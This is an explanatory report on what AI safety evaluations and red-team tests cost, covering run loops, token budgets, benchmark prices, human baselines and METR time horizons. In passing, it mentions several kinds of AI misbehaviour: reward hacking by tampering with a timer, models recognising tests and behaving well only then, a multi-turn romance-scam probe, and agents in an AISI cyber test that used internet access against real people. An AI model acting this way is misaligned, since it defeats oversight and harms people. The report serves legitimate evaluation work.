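# The cost and scope of AI safety evaluations and red-team testing

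## What is a safety evaluation of an AI agent, and what has to be paid for?

A safety evaluation of an AI agent is a structured test of the harm the agent could do, the harm it tends to do, and how easily someone could make it cause harm. An agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions to carry out a task. Most agents in use today combine a language model, which reads and writes text, with software that lets the model run commands, browse websites or send messages. Robots and self-driving cars, which act by moving, are also agents.

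Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their own systems before and after release. Outside testers include government bodies and non-profits such as SecureBio, which examines what models can do in biology. One of the largest government testers is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has 360 million pounds of public funding, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. To test an agent, testers let it act, sometimes for hours, in an environment where it should do no damage, and then work out what it did. Somebody has to build that environment first, and testers usually have to repeat the test many times.

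### Four kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when testers give it every chance to succeed. AISI, for instance, runs agents in a simulated company network and counts how often they complete a 32-step attack. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Developers use these results to decide who can use a model and with what safeguards. The New York Times reported that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026 because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.

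A behaviour evaluation measures what a system tends to do when it could act harmfully. *Best Practice* (2026) calls this a "propensity evaluation". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote it as guidance for outside testers. In November 2026, the Indian newspaper Business Standard described one such test from Anthropic. A second AI model plays a user in a long conversation with the model being tested. The user might ask for help with a romance scam a little at a time, claiming to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. A developer that finds bad behaviour can train the model further, disclose the problem or postpone the release.

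Red-team testing is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail or cause harm. AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which decides what to fix. A successful test produces an example of the system failing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises the practice because most exercises end once harmful text appears, and few compare that text with what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. Researchers who want that comparison run a human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the AI and others without it.

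Safeguard tests measure the strength of a system's protections, such as its training to refuse harmful requests or the filters around it. Red-teamers attack the same protections, and the International Network groups the two activities together, but a safeguard test can also use a fixed set of requests to measure how often the system refuses. In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave separate results for requests that broke its rules and for harmless ones. The harmless requests matter because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the others. Anthropic drew on the testing in that report when it chose to release Opus 4 under its stricter "Level 3" protections and the smaller Sonnet 4 under Level 2.

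A model can need separate runs for each kind of test. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do, and results from that setting do not show how the released product will respond.

### One run from start to finish

AISI's documentation for Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, includes a small hacking exercise called capture the flag. The agent has to find a string of characters, the flag, hidden on a computer. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout, or run.

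The run begins with a task, which consists of an instruction, a starting state of the computer and a rule for what counts as success. A scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and a loop in which to act, sends the model the instruction and a list of the available tools. The model replies with text that contains a command, such as one to list the files in a folder. The scaffold passes the command to the environment. Here the environment is a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system, because no one can be sure in advance that the agent's commands are safe. The sandbox executes the command and returns the output. The scaffold adds the output to the record of the run, which the model reads before it issues its next command.

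The loop continues until a stopping rule ends it. In AISI's example, the agent may submit up to three answers. Testers commonly add a time limit or a token budget, which caps how much text the agent may read and write in one run. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. AISI's cyber tests allowed 2.5 million tokens per task.

Testers then grade the run. For capture the flag, a few lines of code check whether the flag appears in the submitted answer, but many tasks are harder to mark. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, which is the full record of the run, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A travel agent's transcript may end with "your flight has been booked", but the grader has to check the airline's database for a reservation. Code does this quickly and cheaply. Where success is a matter of judgement,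 testers use a second language model with written criteria, which costs more and needs checking against human markers, or they pay human experts, who are slow and expensive. Even a rule that looks sound can produce the wrong grade. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

Somebody should also read the transcripts, or a sample of them, though a single one can fill dozens of pages. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that average pass rates alone leave out important detail.

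An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of what it can do. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. The 98% figure matters when the task is an attack that can be retried, while the 42% figure matters when the agent must resist an attack every time. Google DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then revised the score to about 0.72 after allowing for several attempts, according to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*.

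### The cost formula

The steps of a run give most of the terms in the bill:

> total cost = fixed cost + configurations × tasks × repeats × (model cost + environment cost + grading cost per run)

A configuration is one combination of model, scaffold and token budget. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, notes that agent tests almost always measure the whole configuration rather than the model alone, and that changing the scaffold can multiply the price. Model cost is the charge for tokens. Environment cost covers the computers that host the sandbox, or the robot and the person who resets the objects on its table. Grading cost can be trivial or exceed the cost of the run. In PaperBench, where agents reproduce published machine-learning research, a run costs about 400 dollars in model charges, and grading it costs 66 dollars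 with a small judge model or about 830 with a larger one.

The fixed cost covers the tasks, environments and human baselines that testers need before the first run. A human baseline is the measured time or success of skilled people on the same tasks. Tasks take more labour than one might expect. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on an answer, and that every task should come with a working solution to prove it can be solved. When a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the task is usually broken.

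Evaluators have to pay for engineers to build test environments and, increasingly, for security around them. AISI spent two years on the systems behind its evaluations, which run the tests, isolate them, and provide access to models and computing power. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls, live monitoring of runs and review of test design that the institute added before resuming most of its testing. Some of these are one-off expenses, but live monitoring has to be paid for on every run.

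In an invented example, a tester runs each of 3 configurations 8 times on each of 100 existing tasks, for a total of 2,400 runs. Each run costs 5 dollars: 3.50 for the model, 0.50 for the environment and 1 for grading. The runs cost 12,000 dollars in total, before fixed costs. In the second row below, the agent works ten times as long, so model and environment costs rise tenfold while grading costs stay the same. In the third row, the runs are short again, but the tester needs 100 new tasks, each of which takes a specialist 20 hours to create at 100 dollars an hour.

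| Invented case | Fixed cost (dollars) | Cost per run (dollars) | Cost of 2,400 runs (dollars) | Total (dollars) | Saved by halving the repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs, existing tasks | 0 | 5 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 50% |
| Long runs, existing tasks | 0 | 41 | 98,400 | 98,400 | 50% |
| Short runs, new tasks | 200,000 | 5 | 12,000 | 212,000 | 3% |

When runs are long, the model's tokens make up 85% of the cost, so reducing the number or length of runs is worthwhile. Specialists' time is by far the largest cost when the tasks are new, so a tester who does fewer repeats loses precision and saves almost nothing.

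### Scope, and why it costs money

The scope of a result is the range of conditions it covers: the threats, inputs, tools, users and languages the testers included, and the budget and time they gave the agent. Changing any of these can change the result even if the model stays the same. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes that harm rates depend on the attack method, scoring rule, threat model and choice of samples as well as on the model.

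*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts tests by what they let the agent do. Some allow only text. AgentHarm supplies a fixed set of 104 artificial tools, other tests let the agent run its own code, and a few let it plan over many steps with persistent memory. A model that behaves safely when it can only write may behave differently once it can act, so passing at one level doesn't show that it would pass at the next. How researchers access the model also matters. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* tells them not to test a model through its programming interface if their claim concerns a consumer chatbot, and asks them to account for slang, coded terms and regional differences in cultural norms. Seah and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, also gave language as one of the motives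 for a joint government exercise on data leaks, fraud and cyber threats.

A tester has to trade scope against cost because the terms in the formula multiply. Suppose the tester in the first invented case wants results in five languages and at two token budgets. That takes ten times as many runs, 24,000 in total, and costs at least 120,000 dollars. If the tester still spends only 12,000 dollars, each combination of language and token budget gets 240 runs for 3 configurations and 100 tasks, which is less than one attempt per task in each configuration.

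Lack of time can limit an evaluation before lack of money does. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, although under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the five days but received only four.

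Testers can also try to make each run cheaper by replacing the real environment with a simulator. Engineers have long written simulators by hand, coding the physics of a robot arm or the rules of a road. A world model instead learns from recorded experience to predict what an agent will observe after each action. When testers or trainers use a world model in place of the real environment, it is called a learned simulator. It might feed predicted camera images to a driving policy, the learned rule that turns a car's observations into steering and braking, without putting a car on the road. For software agents, a language model can simulate part of the environment, as in τ-Bench, where one model acts as the customer of a shop or an airline. The savings are worthwhile only if the simulator has high enough fidelity, meaning that it matches the real environment in the respects that affect the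 result.

### Safer than another system, or safe enough

How much scope and fidelity a tester needs depends on the claim. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic explained in November 2026 that when it calls a new model safer than the last one, it is relying on a higher score in tests that somebody designed. That claim ranks the two models, but a decision to release one usually needs evidence that harm will stay below a level somebody has judged tolerable.

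A test can rank agents correctly and still be wrong about whether they meet a threshold. Suppose two agents cause harm in 1% and 3% of real tasks, and a test detects only a tenth of each agent's failures. The measured rates are 0.1% and 0.3%, so the ranking is correct, but a company that tolerates 0.5% would approve both agents even though both exceed the limit. Rankings become unreliable when the error differs between models, for example because a prompt suits one model better, or because one model recognises the test and behaves well during it. Testers call that recognition evaluation awareness, and the International Network cautions that a model may have it without stating it.

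A threshold claim also requires more runs when the tolerated failure rate is lower, since an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks will usually show no failures in a few hundred. It has to account for the severity of each failure as well. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the safety benchmarks it examined reduced safety to a pass or fail rate and ignored severity. Such a rate is acceptable for ranking systems but is a poor basis for a limit on harm.

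In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state the assumptions behind such a claim: that they have considered all the relevant threats, that the test tasks are fair stand-ins for the real ones, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. They judged that many of these assumptions could not yet be well justified.

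## Why has a single agent run become expensive?

The last of Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions is that testers have drawn out a model's full ability, and whether they have depends heavily on how large a budget they give it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a small budget was usually enough in hacking tests until late 2025. Models lost track of where they were or failed to recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly didn't get them further. Recent models can keep making progress through hundreds of commands. A run that lets them do so can use tens of millions of tokens, and on some tasks it also occupies a graphics processor (GPU) for a day.

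### Reading the same text again

Developers charge more for each token a model writes than for each token it reads. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for 24 September 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost 15 dollars per million tokens read and 75 dollars per million written, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents and 40 cents.

An agent reads far more than it writes, because the model keeps nothing in memory between calls and has to reread the whole record of the run at every step. If each step adds *d* tokens to the record, then after *n* steps the model has read

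> d × (1 + 2 + … + n) = d × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. At 1,000 tokens a step, a run of 100 steps leaves a record of 100,000 tokens, but the model reads about 5 million tokens along the way. A run of 200 steps takes about 20 million. At the Opus 4.1 price, doubling the length of the run raises the reading bill from about 76 dollars to about 300.

In practice testers pay less than that. Many providers cache text that the model processed in a recent call and charge less to process it again. Scaffolds can also compact the record by replacing its older part with a summary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. Once the record's length is capped, each extra step costs about as much as the one before, so the total cost grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square. Token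 budgets usually count all the re-reading, cached or not, so an agent that uses 50 million tokens has produced much less than 50 million tokens of new text.

### What a pass through a benchmark costs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and one pass is an attempt by one configuration at every task in it. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, led from Princeton University, gives the fullest public account of what passes cost. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 rollouts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks for about 40,000 dollars, or less than 2 dollars a rollout. A pass through ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, averaged 13 dollars, while one through Online Mind2Web, where agents operate websites, averaged more than 450. The researchers never ran Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about 20,000 dollars. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later put the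 leaderboard's total at about 46,000 dollars for 242 passes, or 190 dollars each.

Those prices are for models from 2025. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports newer prices, collected in June 2026 from a public leaderboard that runs every model in the same scaffold, OpenHands.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 (dollars) | GPT-5.5 (dollars) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
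| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 500 | 715 | 760 | 935 |
| SWT-bench (writing software tests) | 500 | 735 | 460 | 810 |
| Commit0 (building software libraries) | 54 | 674 | 300 | 64 |
| GAIA (questions that need web research) | 165 | 1,305 | 122 | 297 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (repairs that involve images) | 517 | 2,270 | 1,453 | 641 |

The cost per task runs from 74 cents (GPT-5.5 on GAIA) to more than 12 dollars (Claude 5 on Commit0). Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most expensive of the three models on SWE-bench Verified and by far the cheapest on Commit0, so a tester can't predict the bill from the price per token alone. The number of steps the model takes on that kind of task matters as much. Each figure covers only one attempt per task, so testers who need a reliable success rate must pay it several times.

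The choice of scaffold can change the cost of a run more than the choice of task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that an evaluation project called Exgentic spent $22,000 running different agent configurations on identical tasks, and that the most expensive configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest. The article attributes this spread to the scaffold, but configurations also include a model, so some of it may come from model prices. The best-known example from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has the same problem. On Online Mind2Web, a scaffold called Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, while another called SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 and scored two percentage points higher. Kapoor and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on two benchmarks by running the same models in a general-purpose scaffold and in one built for the task. The purpose-built scaffold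 scored higher in 20 of 24 cases, but the general-purpose one was usually cheaper.

Higher spending often did not improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared low and high settings for how much a model reasons before it acts, and in 21 of 36 combinations the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 and answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another cost $1,686 and answered 57.6%. A company choosing an agent for its own use can take the cheaper one. But people testing for dangerous capabilities want the best result any configuration can produce, and they usually don't know which configuration that is until they have paid to run several.

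### When the task needs its own hardware

While an agent waits for a command to finish, the model's developer charges for no tokens, but the computer that hosts the sandbox is still in use. Waiting also makes an evaluation take longer. Some of the leaderboard's benchmarks would have taken weeks to run one task at a time, and Kapoor and colleagues cut this to hours by renting hundreds of virtual machines at once.

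Waiting for an agent to finish costs the most when its task is to train a model. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) gave agents 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and scored them by whether they would have won a medal. Each attempt ran for up to 24 hours on a machine with an Nvidia A10, a mid-range GPU, so one pass through all 75 takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates the total cost of a pass with OpenAI's o1-preview at about 5,500 dollars. About half of that is GPU time, 2,700 dollars at 1.50 dollars an hour, and the rest is for tokens, of which the model read 127.5 million and wrote 15 million.

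Better agents can also make use of more hardware. In 2024 Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a second GPU and saw no clear improvement. In the logs they read, it never tried to use the extra one. Giving it 100 hours instead of 24 raised its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%, for about four times the GPU time. The best agent that year won medals in 16.9% of competitions. By August 2026 the agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) won medals in about 70%, though its reported cost excludes the GPUs. Another recent agent, in *Praxist* (2026), can run up to eight experiments at once for each competition, each on an H100, a much faster and more expensive chip. Its running time totaled about 1,157 hours. If it had used all eight chips throughout, that would come to about 9,300 H100-hours, or $23,000 at $2.50 an hour. The actual cost was probably lower, but it covers only a single pass, with no repeats.

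Grading can need hardware as well. PaperBench, the test in which agents reproduce published research, copies the agent's finished code to a fresh machine with a GPU and runs it again, so that the agent can't just type in the expected results. A language model then marks the work, since a human expert would need tens of hours per paper. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) also offers a version that only inspects the code. This cuts the grading cost from 66 dollars to about 10 per paper, but code that looks right often fails when run, and o1's results on the two versions correlated only weakly (0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

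### What longer runs reveal

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a security company, published results from private hacking tasks. AISI allowed agents 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times the 2.5 million of its earlier cyber tests. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of the tasks.

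When an agent's success rate rises with the logarithm of its token budget, each equal gain multiplies the cost of an attempt. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points for 25 times the tokens. If the trend continued, the next 25 points would take another factor of 25, or 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern on larger tasks in simulated networks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

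McFadyen and colleagues at AISI then tested whether the pattern holds outside hacking. They ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times in the same simple scaffold, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had arrived. It could keep submitting answers until it used up the budget or gave three equivalent answers in a row. They also reused earlier AISI results from 71 capture-the-flag tasks and the 32-step attack on a company network.

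The table compares the largest budget in common use for each benchmark with the one in the experiment.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
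| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because the starting token budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports an improvement of about 25% on the software benchmarks between its starting budget of 1 million tokens and 10 million. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the cap. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 tasks, and the gains varied widely between models.

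On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack. A model giving medical advice can't check its work this way. The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation, since scores there rose by 15.5 points when models found out whether their answers were right and by 8.3 when they didn't. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the scaffold or the grading model could also be holding HealthBench scores down.

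Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. They solved harder tasks and, on most benchmarks, solved them more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks in that analysis, but this improvement was less regular than the others. A new model may therefore cost less to test on older tasks but more overall, because finding its limits requires longer tasks.

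A larger token budget greatly changes the headline results. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI uses a rate of 80% for its narrow hacking tasks. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours, and that of one slightly weaker model from 40 minutes to 4 hours. The larger budget also made progress look faster. With the smaller budget, AISI had estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons grow exponentially, as AISI's use of doubling times implies, the steeper trend shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

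### Why a capped score is a lower bound

McFadyen and colleagues record the number of tokens each run had used when it first reached a correct answer. Call that number *κ*, and treat it as infinite if the run would never get there. With a cap of *t* tokens, the success rate is

> S(t) = share of runs with κ ≤ t

Raising *t* can add runs to this share but can't remove any. At a cap of 10 million tokens, a run that would have succeeded at 12 million looks the same as one that would never have succeeded. The score at the cap is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do in that setup, apart from sampling variation. AISI calls the plot of S(t) against the budget a capability curve, and recommends that testers report it instead of a single score.

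The budget cap matters most when a model fails to carry out an attack, because a single success at any budget is enough to show that it can. To argue that the model is unable to, a tester has to show that its performance leveled off well before the cap, which means paying to continue runs after more spending has stopped improving the results. Even then, a different scaffold might improve the model's performance.

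The formula counts a correct answer whenever it appears, which suits hacking, where an attacker can see whether the break-in worked. But a patient asking for medical advice can't tell which of several answers is best. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

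Any given model probably has a maximum useful run length. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, compares scores with token use across many models and finds diminishing returns, although newer models can make use of more tokens. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents for up to 100 million tokens on open-ended problems where a solution can always get a little better. At first the agents improved faster than they would have by restarting repeatedly and keeping the best attempt, but later they improved more slowly than that. On one packing puzzle, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat both a single long session and ten short ones. The best run length depends on the model and the task, and a tester has to pay for some long runs to find it.

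### How tokens grow with the length of a task

AISI found that tasks that take a skilled person longer also take agents more tokens to solve. It compared the person's time with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the same task, for 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. No model completed the 32-step network attack, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A fixed budget is therefore most likely to stop agents from finishing the longest tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

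AISI describes the relationship as a power law,

> tokens = a × (human time)^b

with *b* between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. It adds that a one-minute task costs an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. These examples don't fit the exponent. An hour is 60 minutes, so an hour-long task should need 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task if *b* is 1, and about 18 times as many if *b* is 0.7. Going from thousands to millions is closer to a thousandfold increase, which would require an exponent near 1.7. Loose wording doesn't explain the gap. Suppose that a minute takes 9,999 tokens and that the week has all 168 hours in it. With an exponent of 1, the week then comes to about 100 million tokens, still well short of billions. AISI lists the underlying analysis as forthcoming, and until it appears I would not set a budget from either the exponent or the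 examples.

Independent evidence gives some support to the lower exponents. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares models with the fastest human solvers on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. For most models, tokens per correct answer grew more slowly than human time, with exponents below 1. The analysis covers only problems that a model solved fairly reliably, and it counts the tokens models wrote but not those they read.

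Both fits include only tasks that some agent has solved, because the other tasks have no cheapest success to measure. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) notes this weakness in its own data. Long tasks that need more than the available budget drop out of the sample, which probably makes the fitted line too flat. The human times are also rough. AISI put the network attack at 14 hours of expert work in its earlier report and at 20 in the later one.

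### Cheap beside a person

The exponent also determines how an agent's cost relative to human pay changes with task length. If it is 1, a task ten times as long costs ten times as much in both tokens and wages, so the ratio stays the same. If it is 0.7, the token cost grows only fivefold, and the agent becomes relatively cheaper on long tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that much of the rise in spending per run comes from agents doing larger tasks, which also cost more when people do them. Its author expects an agent's costs to rise in proportion to task length up to some point, after which each further gain takes more and more computing. More capable models would reach that point on longer tasks. This expectation doesn't establish that the price of agents relative to human labour has stayed the same over time.

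A single run is still cheap in absolute terms. With a limit of 50 million tokens per run, AISI paid about 10 dollars for an average run and less than 60 for the most expensive. Irregular's runs cost from under 1 dollar to nearly 100. By comparison, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, pays people 50 to 100 dollars an hour plus bonuses to attempt its tasks, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At those rates, a 14-hour task costs at least 700 dollars per attempt. The cost of an agent run can still grow quickly, however. If AISI's most expensive run used its whole token budget, it cost at most 1.20 dollars per million tokens. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. At AISI's rate, one such attempt would cost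 up to 1,200 dollars.

A success can also cost much more than a single run. Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. If a 10-dollar run works one time in twenty, each success costs 200 dollars. On difficult tasks, this figure first fell as the budget rose, because more runs had time to finish, then climbed as more money went to runs that were going to fail anyway. The budget that gives the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone who wants the task done, but it may be too small for a safety tester, because a well-funded attacker could accept a higher cost.

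Comparisons between agents and people are fair only if both have similar resources, and often they don't. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr points out that the human researchers in PaperBench had four times as long as the agents, but concedes that this may have been reasonable in 2025, when models stopped improving after a few hours. METR (2026) recommends converting everything to a common unit such as dollars, and notes that on most tasks an agent's returns flatten sooner than a person's.

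The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR applied this to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR roughly estimates that people spent about 2,500 dollars' worth of time on each 1% improvement in speed. It let each agent spend up to 10,000 dollars per run on tokens and computing, then worked out the break-even budget, at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, which ranged from 0 to 3,300 dollars depending on the model, the agent is the better buy. The best agents were therefore better value than people only for small improvements. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the later Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps for similar performance, which would raise the break-even budget if it holds on this task.

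## What do test tasks, human experts and access to models cost, and who pays?

To compare agents with people on the training contest, METR needed an estimate of what the people's work cost. According to The Decoder, METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours per 1% gain in speed, which METR priced at $150 an hour. METR stresses that the result is very uncertain. Interviewing people costs less than timing them at work, which becomes harder to afford as tasks get longer. Cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of timing people, writing the tasks, buying specialist material or getting into a developer's offices.

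### Building a long task

A tester can't make a 20-hour task by putting 20 one-hour tasks in a row. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task as a single piece of work that nobody could easily split among several people, so 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A suitable long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives two examples from METR's collection. In the first, a programmer takes about eight hours to write custom GPU code that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies while keeping all its functions. The second, one of the hardest in the collection, takes about 30 hours and involves repairing the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot so that the robot follows a curved path quickly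 even when its wheels slip.

Whoever writes a task has to include everything an employee would have picked up on the job, since neither the agent nor the person hired to attempt the task will know it. They also need a scoring program that is hard to fool. An agent told to make a program faster might tamper with the timer instead, which researchers call reward hacking.

Even experienced testers design many flawed tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original tasks and revised another 53, together 40% of the old suite. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy opportunities for reward hacking. METR had been publishing results from the old suite since March 2025.

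METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. In theory these runs take a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the software that runs the tasks breaks down or the tasks need fixing. After the agents finish, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for reward hacking, and several people then review every run that looks suspicious.

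AI can't yet take over the work of designing evaluations. METR recently asked models to invent new ones for its own use, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Timing the experts

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to measure how long tasks take people. They have about five years of experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and are asked to work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one slow worker distorts less than the ordinary average. If two people succeed in 4 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is √(4 × 16) = 8 hours and the ordinary average is 10. METR thinks its times are probably still too long, because a contractor knows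 much less about the work than someone who does it every day.

Suppose a tester wants 50 new tasks of 32 hours each and two human times for each task:

> 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours of expert work

At the 50 to 100 dollars an hour that METR pays, wages for 3,200 hours come to 160,000 to 320,000 dollars before bonuses. Only successful attempts produce a usable time, but the tester also has to pay people who work for 30 hours and fail. If half of the attempts fail and take just as long, the tester pays for 6,400 hours. At 150 dollars an hour, the rate METR assumed for the training contest, wages come to 960,000 dollars. Finding the experts and writing the tasks adds to this, so the full cost could easily exceed a million dollars.

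Money may not be enough to get people to do the longest tasks. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers to do it, since many would have to quit their jobs. So far METR has mostly estimated how long people take on long tasks rather than measuring it. Its enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them.

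Finding suitable people is also getting harder because most software engineers now depend on AI. Someone who hasn't worked without it for a year might take 20 hours on a task that would have taken them 8 hours in 2024. If METR recorded this as a 20-hour task, any agent that solved the task would look more capable than it is.

### When agents pass almost everything

METR uses the human times to fit a curve to each model's results. The curve has the form

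> p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where *p* is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon at a 50% success rate, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To locate *h*, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails. Suppose an agent solves 80% of the longest tasks in a suite, and these take people 10 hours. The formula then gives h = 10 × 4^(1/b). That is 20 hours if *b* is 2, 40 hours if *b* is 1, and 72 hours if *b* is 0.7. With only a handful of failures to go on, a tester can't say which value of *b* is right. Researchers say that such a suite has saturated. It can still show that the agent is at least fairly capable, but it can't show what is beyond the agent.

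Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded at more than 80% of METR's tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14 and a half hours to 8 or 20. Estimates for recent models also depend more on the method of analysis. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

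After the task suite was enlarged in January, METR re-tested some models on it. The table shows the results, with confidence intervals in brackets, and gives an idea of how much new tasks improve precision.

| | Old suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
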